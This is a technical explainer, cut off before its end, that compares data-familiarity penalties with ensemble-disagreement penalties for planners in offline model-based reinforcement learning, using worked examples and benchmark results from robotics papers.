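# Staying near the training data or penalizing model disagreement: two warning signals for agents that plan with learned models

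## What the two signals measure and where they agree

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. In the offline version, it learns only from a fixed log of past experience and can't gather more before it acts. Some of its predictions will be wrong, so designers subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that passes through situations where they distrust the model. Two popular ways to identify those situations are to measure how much training data lies nearby, and to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ.

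The two signals can favour different plans. For example, a robot arm might have to push a block across a table, using a log of 10,000 past pushes, nearly all of them in the middle. One route runs along the far edge, where the log holds only a couple of dozen pushes, but the tabletop looks the same as everywhere else and five models all predict that the block will stop within a millimetre of the same spot. The other route stays in the middle, among thousands of recorded pushes, but includes a nudge on the block's corner, where a tiny difference in contact sends it left or right, so the five predictions scatter over several centimetres. A penalty for straying from the data favours the middle route, while a penalty for disagreement favours the edge. Which route is safer depends on things neither penalty measures, such as whether the edge really behaves like the middle and what the block might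 hit.

### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This narrow meaning is enough for planning, though *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also use the term for general-purpose simulators of all kinds. The state may be a list of positions and speeds, or a compressed code that a neural network computes from a camera image.

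*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) uses a small and fairly typical planner. A simulated robot has to cross an arena ten metres square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. At each decision, the planner draws 50 candidate sequences of ten actions. For each candidate, it feeds the first action to the world model, feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and continues to the tenth. This chain of predictions, each built on the last, is called a rollout. The planner scores each rollout by how close to the goal it ends, and the robot starts on the best one. Other methods use rollouts to train a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, and they have the same problem.

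When a planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the model is unbiased, and the error grows as the planner considers more plans. Suppose 50 plans are all worth exactly 10, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 50 estimates averages about 12.25. With 1,000 plans, it averages about 13.24.

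A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove that the value a planner loses by trusting its estimates is at most the sum of two terms. The first term is small if there is at least one good plan whose value the model does not badly underestimate, and a few expert demonstrations in the log are usually enough to ensure this. The second term is the model's largest overestimate of any plan's value. Demonstrations do little to reduce it because they contain no information about the huge number of plans that no expert would try.

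Model exploitation means choosing a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will go well. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, described an early form of it, in which a policy looks good in the learned model but fails in the real environment, usually because it visits states far from the training distribution. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), a planner found a sequence of actions that, according to the model, let a simulated humanoid float in midair. A robot that can keep collecting data tries such a plan, fails, and adds the failure to the log. An agent that has only a fixed log cannot correct its model this way. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, consider applications such as driving and healthcare, where people want to avoid trying a plan just to see what happens.

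A better model can only partly solve the problem. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) define exploitation as a reversal in ranking, where one policy is better than another in reality but worse according to the model. They prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, such a reversal exists for every model that distinguishes between policies but does not rank them exactly as reality does. The proof requires only that the set of policies include small variations in every direction around some policy. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies does not rule out these reversals.

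Their more practical result limits the size of the reversals. Let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.01 and about 10 steps effectively count, the total reward is at most 10, and the theorem rules out reversals larger than about 0.83. If about 100 steps count, the total is at most 100, and the theorem rules out only reversals larger than about 50. A model whose probabilities are off by at most one percentage point at each step can therefore still, in the worst case, be badly wrong about which of two long plans is better.

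### The penalized objective

The standard defence changes the score. Write r(s,a) for the predicted reward of taking action a in state s, and u(s,a) for some measure of how little the model deserves trust there. The planner then maximizes, over the steps of an imagined rollout,

Σ [ r(s,a) − β · u(s,a) ]

where β is a number that the designer picks. The subtracted part, β · u(s,a), is the conservatism penalty. If one plan promises a reward of 10 with a total u of 4, and another promises 8 with a total u of 1, the riskier-looking plan wins for any β below two thirds and loses above it. With β at zero the planner is back to believing everything the model predicts. With β very large it hardly cares about reward and goes wherever u is smallest.

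Yu and colleagues justify this form with an exact identity. The return the model predicts for a policy, minus the return the policy really earns, equals a discounted sum of discrepancies along the imagined rollout. Each discrepancy is the average true value of the next state under the model's prediction, minus the average under the real dynamics. Nobody can compute these discrepancies because the true values are unknown. But bounded rewards bound the values, so the discrepancy at each step is at most a constant times the model's prediction error at that step. If u is at least as large as that error everywhere, and β is large enough to cover the constant, the penalized score never exceeds the policy's real return. A planner that maximizes the score is therefore maximizing a lower bound on its real return.

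The guarantee holds only if u meets this condition. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls such a u an "error oracle", and nobody has one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes the oracle, while their implementation estimates the error with heuristics. The dispute between familiarity and disagreement is about what to use instead of the oracle.

The shape of the penalty varies between methods but matters less here. Some methods end a rollout in a heavily penalized state once u passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because a plan can then take a few risky steps and return to safer states.

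### Familiarity and disagreement

A familiarity signal is any measure of how much training data lies at or near a state and action. It can be an estimate of probability density, in which case u is usually the negative logarithm of the density, so rare inputs get large penalties. It can also be the distance to the nearest recorded example. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a similar penalty, which is zero inside a dense region of data and grows ever more steeply as the agent moves out of it. Or it can be based on a behaviour prior, a model of which actions the data collector took in each state, with u large for actions the collector seldom chose. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are called out-of-distribution, and all of these measures are meant to quantify how unfamiliar an input is.

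All of them also depend on what the state description contains. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that, for robots that see through a camera, the distance between images reflects only appearance, so it doesn't detect a change in friction that leaves the image the same.

Density and behaviour priors measure different things, though people often treat them as interchangeable. A behaviour prior gives the likelihood of an action given the state, while joint density multiplies that likelihood by the state's share of the data. In each case, the penalty is the negative natural log. Say that in a log of 10,000 steps, the robot visited an odd state twice and took the same action both times. A behaviour prior fitted to this log gives that action a likelihood of 1 and a penalty of zero, despite having only two examples. If the robot also visited a common state 5,000 times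 and took a certain action on 250 of those visits, that action has a likelihood of 0.05 and a penalty of about 3.0. Joint density reverses the order, with a penalty of about 8.5 for the pair with two examples and about 3.7 for the pair with 250.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, built small test problems around this mistake. Several existing algorithms got worse for a while as the log grew, because rare states began to appear in it with too few visits to be judged reliably, and the algorithms relied on them anyway. They fixed this by using only state-action pairs whose joint density exceeds a threshold. A separate check on the state is needed because a behaviour prior measures only how usual an action is in a given state, not how usual the state itself is.

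To measure ensemble disagreement, the designer trains several models on the same data, varying only such things as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and takes the spread of their predictions as u. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses the simplest version, the standard deviation of the models' average predictions. The models should agree where data are plentiful, because the data force them to the same answer, and differ in empty regions, where their predictions depend on random differences in training.

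If three models predict that a block will slide 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 centimetres, their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the predictions, is about 0.08 centimetres. If they predict 2, 4 and 9, it is about 2.9. This calculation doesn't use the true distance. If the block in the first case actually slides 7 centimetres, the models' average squared error is exactly the sum of the squared error of their mean prediction (9) and their squared standard deviation (less than 0.01). Disagreement measures only the second part, so an error that all the models share doesn't increase it, however large the error is.

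The observed residual, the gap between what the model predicted and what then happened, does include the shared mistake. But as Khan and Šiljak note, it is available only after the robot has taken the step, and a planner needs the warning while the rollout is still imaginary.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Advocates of ensembles usually say that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty. The usual example is a coin flip, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the prototypical case of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose you have a fair coin but don't know it's fair. After ten flips, your estimate of its chance of heads has a standard error of about 0.158, so you can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction. After a thousand flips, the standard error is about 0.016. The extra flips have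 reduced your epistemic uncertainty, which is your ignorance about the coin. The next flip is still as unpredictable as before because of aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in outcomes that remains however much data you collect.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total expected squared error. Suppose you score heads as 1 and tails as 0, and predict the next flip of a fair coin using the average of the flips so far. The expected squared error is 0.25, which is aleatoric, plus 0.25 divided by the number of flips so far, which is epistemic. The total is 0.275 after ten flips and 0.25025 after a thousand, so almost all of it is aleatoric even after ten flips. A penalty on total unpredictability would hardly change between the two cases, although you know far more about the coin after a thousand flips.

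Textbooks tend to define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that this definition needs a qualification, using a construction roughly like the following. You have an ordinary fair coin and a closed box containing a second coin, which is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. You could flip the ordinary coin a million times without learning anything about the boxed one, though a single flip of the boxed coin would tell you which kind it is. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore better defined as uncertainty that more data *of the right kind* would remove, and a robot with a fixed log may lack that kind of data because the data collector never gathered it.

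What counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. If friction varies from floor to floor and the inputs don't reveal it, the variation is noise for that model, even though a better sensor would make it predictable.

A familiarity signal measures none of this because it doesn't use outcomes, which some people count as a strength. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a paper on heart-support pumps, argues that earlier uncertainty penalties don't separate randomness in the environment from lack of data, and that density measures only lack of data.

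### A case in which the rankings match

The two signals still often agree, and a counting example shows why. In a log of 10,000 transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed, one state-action pair appears 10 times and another appears 1,000 times. For both pairs, the block slips half of the time.

The familiarity signal depends only on the counts. The rare pair makes up 0.001 of the data and the common pair 0.1, so a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the share is about 6.9 for the rare pair and 2.3 for the common one. For disagreement, suppose each model in the ensemble takes its own random resample of the log and estimates the chance of slipping by counting. The estimates will spread by roughly their standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true chance and n the count. That gives about 0.158 for the rare pair and 0.016 for the common one.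 Both signals steer the planner towards the common pair.

Most people who treat the two signals as substitutes are thinking of cases where they agree. In theoretical work on small problems, the penalty often depends directly on how many times a state-action pair appears in the data. For example, *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has an error term that shrinks with the square root of that count. At that scale, being unfamiliar and being uncertain are nearly the same thing. Neural networks often behave similarly. *UNIQ* (2026) cites earlier tests in which ensembles disagreed little on inputs like their training data and a good deal on inputs unlike it.

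The two signals can agree on ranking but still differ in size. Here is the same example, followed by a log a hundred times larger with the same proportions.

| Size of log | Count for the pair | Share of data | Negative log of share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.158 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0016 |

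In the larger log, the rare pair has a thousand examples, as many as the common pair had in the smaller log, and the counters now estimate its slipping rate just as accurately. But its density penalty has not changed. Penalties based on a behaviour prior also do not shrink with more data. Buckman and colleagues show that, as a result, a planner penalized for every departure from the data collector's habits may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data.

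The matching ranks also rest on two assumptions that I would not expect a real robot to satisfy.

The matching ranks also rest on two assumptions that a real robot has little reason to satisfy.

The ranking depends on two assumptions. The first is that both outcomes are equally random. If the block at the rare pair slips 999 times in 1,000, the standard error there is about 0.010 even with ten examples. That is below the common pair's 0.016, so the ranking reverses. The second is that examples of one pair affect the model's predictions only for that pair. This holds for a model that counts outcomes separately for each pair, but a neural network applies what it learns about one push to thousands of similar ones, so ten examples at the edge of the table may be plenty, or may mislead.

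### Three yardsticks for real risk

Researchers measure risk in at least three ways, and whether a signal predicts risk depends on which measure is used. The simplest is one-step prediction error, the difference between the next state the model predicts and the actual next state. It is easy to measure on held-out data, and both signals are more direct proxies for it than for the other measures.

Planning involves more than one step, so error can also be measured over a whole plan, either as how far a rollout drifts from what really happens or as how much return the robot loses by following a plan whose return the model overestimated. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) gives the example of contact, after which the predicted and real paths can soon diverge even though the error at each step is small. Other errors do not matter, because they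 do not change which plan is best. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* reports that squared prediction error was a poor guide to planning performance. In its example, the robot has to catch a ball in a cup, and the model can get a good deal wrong as long as it does not let the ball pass through the cup's wall.

The last measure is harm, such as a collision, an injured patient or a broken gripper. A plan can cause harm even when the model predicts its outcome perfectly, if the reward leaves out what matters, and a large prediction error in an empty room may hurt nobody. In Wang's arena, adding a penalty on ensemble disagreement raised the share of runs that ended in a collision from 26% to 34%, with the world model and the planner unchanged.

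## The case for staying near the training data

Engineers usually test a world model by its average error on held-out examples from the log. But how much performance the agent loses depends on the gap between how well the model predicts the chosen plan will do and how well that plan actually does. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that average error on the data neither bounds nor tracks this gap once the agent's actions lead away from the data. In its experiments, planning success tracked the model's error away from the data, not its error near the data.

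*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example of a robot pushing a T-shaped block to a target position. The planner scores a plan by the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, so lower is better. An expert's plan scored 4.75. The planner searched by sampling plans at random, keeping the best few and sampling again around them. It found a plan that scored 4.40, but the largest action in that plan was 2.32 times the expert's largest. The planner got its better score by moving away from what the expert did. Pham and Bera don't claim that every search ends this way.

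Advocates of familiarity signals distrust error estimates that come from the models themselves, such as ensemble disagreement, because the same networks, trained on the same log, produce both the prediction and the estimate of its error. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that ensembles tend to underestimate the true uncertainty, and that Gaussian processes, which produce error bars along with their predictions, rarely scale to problems with many dimensions. Finding the distance from an action to the nearest recorded example requires only the log and a way to measure distance.

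That independence is complete only for the first step of a plan. The planner knows the current state, but the world model predicts every later one, so the planner measures how far those predicted states are from the training data. If the model wrongly predicts that a push will leave the block in the middle of the table, the next step can seem close to the data even though the real block is at the edge. The argument therefore has to be made one step at a time. If the current state and action are close to the data, the model should predict the next state well, so the planner measures the next distance from roughly the right place, and so on to the end of the plan.

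Behaviour constraints are the simplest way to act on this view. Two well-known methods from 2019 apply them without a world model. Both learn a value function, which estimates the future reward that follows each action, and a policy can exploit its errors much as a planner exploits errors in a world model. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, trains a model to generate actions like the data collector's, adjusts a few of them slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Behavior Regularized Actor Critic (BRAC), by Wu, Tucker and Nachum, allows any action but subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's choices diverge from the collector's.

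### Lyapunov density models

A rule that checks each action separately can lead an agent into a trap. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, which I restate here with small numbers.

An agent starts at position 0 on a line, moves left or right in whole steps, and earns more reward the further right each action takes it. Half of the data covers trips from 0 to −4, where the agent then stays. The other half covers trips from 0 to 4, where the data collector took one of a thousand possible actions at random and stopped recording. Each step on these trips makes up 0.1 of the data, as does staying at −4. Each of the thousand actions at position 4 makes up 0.0001.

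Now suppose a planner looks four steps ahead and rejects any plan with a step rarer than 0.05. The plan of four steps to the right passes and earns the most reward, so the agent moves to 1. From there, the only logged action is another step right. The agent ends up at 4, where every action is rare. A planner with a longer horizon would detect this trap, but Kang and colleagues prove that for every horizon there is a dataset with a trap just beyond it, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the density perfectly.

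Their remedy is to score an action by the rarest step that the agent will have to take after it, assuming it makes the best choices from then on. Let P(s,a) be the density of the data at a state and action, and let E(s,a) = −log P(s,a), so that rare steps have high values. The score G starts out equal to E, and the algorithm then updates it repeatedly with the rule

G(s,a) = max{ E(s,a), min over a′ of G(s′,a′) }

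where s′ is the state that follows. The rule takes a minimum because the agent can choose its next action, and a maximum because a single rare step is enough to spoil a path.

In the example, E is about 2.3 for the common steps and 9.2 for the actions at position 4. The first update raises G to 9.2 for the step from 3 to 4, the second does the same for the step from 2 to 3, and after four updates G is also 9.2 for the first step to the right. G stays at 2.3 for the first step to the left, so a planner that accepts only actions with G below 3 goes left.

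Kang and colleagues call G a Lyapunov density model, after the Lyapunov functions that control engineers use to show that a system can stay near a stable point. If G(s,a) is at most −log c, the agent can continue forever without taking a step with density below c. This follows from the update rule, which ensures that G is never lower than E and that, after any acceptable action, at least one next action has a G no higher than that of the action before it.

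The guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and an exact G, but Kang and colleagues train a neural network to approximate G. Their bound for this version weakens with errors in the density model or the fit. It also weakens if they use a discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a c of 0.1 and no errors in the density model or the fit, the guaranteed density is about 0.0014 after ten steps and about six in a billion after twenty. Without discounting, this decay disappears, but the bound requires an extra assumption about how the system settles over time.

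The agent's freedom also depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues consider a system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. If the data come from random, mostly small actions, they are densest for actions too weak to stop the spiral, so the agent can stay in dense data only within a tiny region. The agent can stay in most of the dense region if the data were collected with a stabilizing controller.

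Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: hopping a one-legged robot to a target, landing a lunar lander on its pad without crashing, and keeping a patient's blood glucose near a set level. The logs contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. They ran the same planner with a limit on G, a limit on E, a limit on the disagreement among five models, or no limit, and repeated each test with five random seeds. The limit on G worked best on all three tasks, and the other two limits both worked better than none.

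This is better evidence for looking ahead than for preferring density to disagreement. The planner considered only one action at a time, so G was the only constraint that accounted for later steps. The update rule doesn't require E to come from a density. If E were ensemble disagreement instead, G would measure the worst disagreement that the agent can't avoid, and that would have been a fairer comparison. Before training G for the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues also marked the points where episodes had ended early as low-density, which gave G information about failures.

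The hopper's behavior also depended heavily on the threshold. With a loose limit on G it fell over, with a moderate one it hopped to the target, and with the strictest it stayed close to the data by standing still, so it never reached the target. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that a model can be inaccurate even when its input is in-distribution. They use the in-distribution condition because it is simple and common.

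### Score-guided planning

Kang and colleagues' planner picks the best of about a thousand random actions, or 8,000 for the lander. Random sampling works poorly when a plan contains thousands of numbers. A planner can instead compute a gradient, the direction in which to change all the numbers at once to improve the plan. For this to work, a penalty must be large far from the data and must also decrease towards it.

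Suh and colleagues designed a penalty with this property. For a state-action pair x and recorded pairs xᵢ, they define a smoothed squared distance to the data:

d(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + constant

As σ shrinks towards zero, the penalty becomes half the squared distance to the nearest recorded pair. With a larger σ, the number of examples matters too. A thousand examples at the same spot lower the penalty by 6.9σ² compared with a single example, which is 6.9 when σ is 1 but only 0.07 when σ is 0.1. A larger σ therefore makes the penalty behave more like a density and less like a plain distance.

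If you add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every recorded pair, and p(x) is the density of the noisy copies, then the smoothed squared distance equals −σ² log p(x) up to a constant. This lets Suh and colleagues borrow a technique from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They train a network to point from noisy copies back towards the originals, and it learns the gradient of log p(x), known as the score. The planner can follow the score without computing the density.

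A learned density can be accurate everywhere and still have the wrong gradient, a problem that learning the gradient directly avoids. For example, adding 0.01 × cos(1000x) to a correct curve changes its values by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by as much as 10.

Distance also gives a bound on the model's error, provided that the error can't change too quickly. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

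error at x ≤ error at the nearest data point + L × distance to that point

L is called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the model is off by 1 millimetre at the nearest recorded push, and L is half a millimetre per centimetre. Six centimetres away, the error is at most 4 millimetres. If L is ten times larger, the limit is 31 millimetres. L is usually unknown, but Suh and colleagues suggest estimating it from how much the error varies between pairs of recorded examples. They consider this easier to analyse than the behaviour of several randomly initialized networks.

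Their other argument against ensembles is that a search that reduces disagreement can stop away from the data. Suppose the log has examples at x = 0 and x = 1, and two models' predictions differ by x(x − 1)(x − 3). The models agree at both examples, but by chance they also agree at x = 3. A search that starts at x = 4 and follows the gradient to reduce disagreement stops at 3, two units from the nearest example. A search that reduces distance to the data continues to 1. With more models, exact agreement away from the data is unlikely, but disagreement can still have a local minimum there, which is enough to stop the search.

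Suh and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the smoothed distance almost surely ends at a recorded example if σ gradually shrinks to zero and the step sizes are suitable. The proof applies to the exact distance, not to the learned score they use in practice. A signal might also predict model error well even if it is hard to search with.

### Tests of score-guided planning

In the first test, a cart had to swing a pole upright over 60 steps, using a model trained on a million random examples from a limited range of states. Without a penalty, the planner chose a path outside that range and failed. Score-guided planning stayed within the range and succeeded, at a much lower true cost than planners that penalized disagreement among six models. Among those planners, random search eventually did better than gradient search, even though it tried only ten plans per round. Suh and colleagues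 take this as a sign that gradient search got stuck in local minima.

Next, they had each planner move a dot to a goal using 32-by-32 images as controls. Each plan had 15 images, or 15,360 numbers. The table gives each planner's predicted cost and the actual cost when it carried out its plan.

| Planner | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score-guided | 88 | 125 |
| No penalty | 0.8 | 1,862 |
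| Disagreement, gradient search | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| Disagreement, random search | 2,245 | 2,902 |

The planner without a penalty clearly exploited the model, since its predicted cost was almost zero and its actual cost was huge. But the planners that penalized disagreement produced plans that were bad even according to the model, so they failed because the search hadn't found a good plan. Suh and colleagues also multiplied both kinds of penalty by the same β of 0.5, although distance and disagreement have different units, so the disagreement penalty may have been badly scaled.

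They then tested the method on a real robot that pushed a box, with about 100 demonstrations and 750 transitions. The state consisted of the positions of the pusher and of markers on the box. Without a penalty, the predicted markers drifted into arrangements that no rigid box could have. With the penalty, they kept their shape, and the average final cost fell from 51.2 to 8.9, from 35.9 to 7.7 and from 61.4 to 9.1 for three goals, with five trials each. This shows that a familiarity penalty can help with very little data, but the trials only compared it with using no penalty, so they don't show that it is better than a disagreement penalty.

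Suh and colleagues made the most direct comparison with an ensemble method on D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated robots where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. They compared their method with imitation of the data collector and with MOPO, Yu and colleagues' method, which estimates uncertainty with an ensemble. Two years later, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) listed much higher scores for MOPO in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from a reproduction on version 2 of the datasets.

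| Data and robot | Imitation | MOPO, 2023 list | MOPO, 2025 list | Score-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, halfcheetah | 2.1 | 35.4 | 38.5 | 31.3 |
| Random, hopper | 1.6 | 11.7 | 31.7 | 12.3 |
| Random, walker | 9.8 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Medium, halfcheetah | 42.6 | 42.3 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Medium, hopper | 52.9 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| Medium, walker | 75.3 | 17.8 | 84.1 | 36.2 |
| Medium-expert, halfcheetah | 55.2 | 63.3 | 90.8 | 61.6 |
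| Medium-expert, hopper | 52.5 | 23.7 | 81.6 | 109.2 |
| Medium-expert, walker | 107.5 | 44.6 | 112.9 | 103.0 |

Score-guided planning has a higher mean score than MOPO on seven of the nine datasets when MOPO's scores are taken from the 2023 list, though three of those leads are smaller than the variation between runs. With the scores from the 2025 list, it leads on only two. This second comparison is rough because the dataset versions may differ, but it's enough to cast doubt on the seven wins. Score-guided planning also scored lower than plain imitation on both walker datasets that contain skilled behaviour, and less than half as much on the medium one.

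MOPO and score-guided planning differ in more than their penalties, so even a reliable gap between their results couldn't be attributed to the penalty alone. MOPO trains a policy on imagined rollouts and then runs that policy. Score-guided planning makes a new five-step plan before every action, and Suh and colleagues adjusted β for each environment.

Liu, Fang and colleagues made a closer comparison by keeping most of MOPO's training procedure, including the ensemble that generates rollouts, but using the squared length of the score as the penalty. Their method averaged 82.0 on twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 70.3 for MOPO, 80.0 for a newer penalty based on disagreement, and 78.8 for one based on estimated counts, which also measures familiarity. On NeoRL, a benchmark with data from more cautious policies, their method averaged 67.0 and the newer disagreement penalty 60.7, but more than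 four points of that gap came from a single dataset.

They attribute the improvement to what they call cliffs, places where the density of the data changes sharply. In a small test, the data filled a square evenly and the goal lay just inside its edge. Only their method found the best path, while the count and disagreement penalties kept the agent too far from the edge and therefore from the goal. But the length of the score doesn't measure distance from the data, because the score is zero exactly halfway between two equal clusters, where their pulls cancel, however far away the clusters are.

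### Giving up extrapolation

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their method discourages extrapolation, which is a disadvantage when the networks have learned a rule that holds beyond the data. They argue that this can also be an advantage, and built a test to show it. An agent moves around a plane, where each action adds to its position except in a hole in the middle, where actions have no effect. The log covers everything except the hole. An ensemble easily learns the rule that holds outside the hole and wrongly predicts, with high confidence, that it also holds inside. The planner that penalizes disagreement heads straight across the hole and gets stuck, while the score-guided planner goes around it.

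If the ground in the hole had been ordinary, the straight path would have been shorter and just as safe. The log would look the same either way. The test therefore measures how much caution helps when extrapolation fails, but not how often extrapolation fails.

The hole also shows a weakness in the Lipschitz bound. The model's error is close to zero everywhere outside the hole, so an L estimated from pairs of recorded examples would be close to zero too. The bound would then wrongly put the error inside the hole near zero. The true error jumps at the hole's edge, and no finite L allows for a jump. The planner avoids the hole because it penalizes distance from the data, with a weight the designer picks, rather than the estimated error.

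Too much smoothing can make the penalty push the agent away from the data. When σ is large compared with the spacing of the data, the score points towards the average of all the examples. If the examples surround a region with no data, their average may lie inside it, and the penalty then pushes the agent there. Suh and colleagues found that a σ between 0.05 and 0.3 often worked well on rescaled data, and they recommend checking that the learned score leads back to real examples before using it to plan.

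An agent that stays near the data can still combine parts of different trajectories. In another test, some demonstrations ran from the bottom left to the top right and others from the top left to the bottom right. The planner joined familiar steps from both to get from the bottom left to the bottom right, which no demonstration had done. Suh and colleagues didn't test the method with random outcomes, and they note that it can take one to two seconds per iteration, which is slow for controlling a robot in real time.

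### Planners that use the idea now

Several recent planners stay near the training data through the way they generate plans, so they don't need a separate penalty. *VPFlow* (2026) starts with a policy that turns random noise into actions like those in the data. Its planner searches over the noise instead of the actions, which keeps candidate actions close to the data. *LeFlow* (2026) learns from past trajectories to generate sequences of compressed states, then checks them with the world model. *MODIP* (2026) plans inside a world model that works with compressed states and guides its search with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step.

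*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit penalty. It trains a network to produce plans and penalizes actions that are unusual under a behaviour prior, which is a model of the actions in the data. The penalty is zero for any action no more unusual than the 95th percentile of real ones, then grows with the square of the excess. If the cutoff is 2, an action that scores 1.5 gets no penalty, one that scores 3 gets a penalty of 1, and one that scores 5 gets a penalty of 9. The planner can therefore choose freely among ordinary actions without copying any of them. At its better replanning interval, it succeeded in at least 92% of trials on each of four simulated tasks, but it had other new features, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Because the penalty depends on this prior, it can also miss rare states.

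Pham and Bera rely on familiarity more loosely. Their planner starts its search from a plan that a network learned from past data, checks the predicted outcome in two ways, and limits actions to the permitted range. Average success on the same kind of tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. They point out that these steps don't guarantee that the final plan is near the data.

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) keeps the robot near expert data but trains the world model on a broader set. Sun and Song train a diffusion policy only on expert demonstrations, and train the world model on those demonstrations plus the policy's own attempts, including failures. While the robot works, they measure the distance from its current compressed state to the nearest expert state. If this exceeds a threshold, they use the world model to steer the policy towards actions that should bring the robot back.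 The world model's training data therefore includes many of the mistakes it has to help correct, which expert data alone would not include.

With a fifth of the usual demonstrations, Sun and Song's method raised success from 68% to 85% on a task where two robot arms pass a hammer between them, and from 27% to 39% on a tool-hanging task. On a real robot that had to fit a belt around two pulleys, successes rose from 22 to 30 out of 40 trials. In one failed attempt by a rival method, the distance rose sharply when the arms missed the handover. But Sun and Song's method measures distance from expert behaviour, so a state can count as unfamiliar even if it appears often in the world model's training data and the model predicts it well. It also corrects only small, short-term deviations and needs access to the original demonstrations.

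## The case for penalizing disagreement among models

A penalty for unfamiliarity makes an agent cautious about everything the data collector rarely did, even where the model predicts it well. People who prefer ensembles think caution should depend on what the data leave unknown and fade as more data reduce the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues give two reasons for letting an agent go beyond the logged behaviour. That behaviour is often mediocre, so the log may not contain the best plan, and the agent's task may differ from the collector's. They want a penalty that grows with the model's error, so that an unfamiliar step gets only a small penalty if the model predicts it accurately.

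*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction. It calls a state and action "known" if the agent can guarantee that the model is accurate there, and "unknown" otherwise. Having many examples nearby helps to provide that guarantee. A good description of the state, such as one that reflects the physics, also helps because it lets the model apply what it learned elsewhere.

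### Training an ensemble

In MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, each model is a neural network with four layers of 200 units. Given a state and an action, it predicts the mean and variance of the next state and reward. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Yu and colleagues train seven networks separately, test them on 1,000 held-out transitions, and keep the best five. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks.

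A straight-line example shows why the members diverge where data are thin. Suppose a log holds 100 pushes whose forces average 2 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance the block slides increases linearly with force, plus random variation of about 1 centimetre. If you fit a line to each of many random resamples of this log, the lines' predictions for a 2-newton push have a standard deviation of about 0.1 centimetres. For a 4-newton push, far beyond most of the data, small differences in slope raise the standard deviation to about 0.41 centimetres. With 10,000 pushes, these standard deviations fall to about 0.01 and 0.041 centimetres.

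Neural networks show the same pattern. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes a test where the log covered only one arm of a two-armed slot machine, which paid out half the time. The models' estimates for that arm were close to each other, and their disagreement about the other arm was about ten times as large.

### MOPO's guarantee

If the penalty is at least as large as the harm that the model's errors can do, a policy's penalized score never exceeds its real return. Yu and colleagues use this to prove how good the chosen policy must be. For any policy π, let P(π) be the total penalty that π collects in imagined rollouts. Then

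real return of the chosen policy ≥ real return of π − 2P(π)

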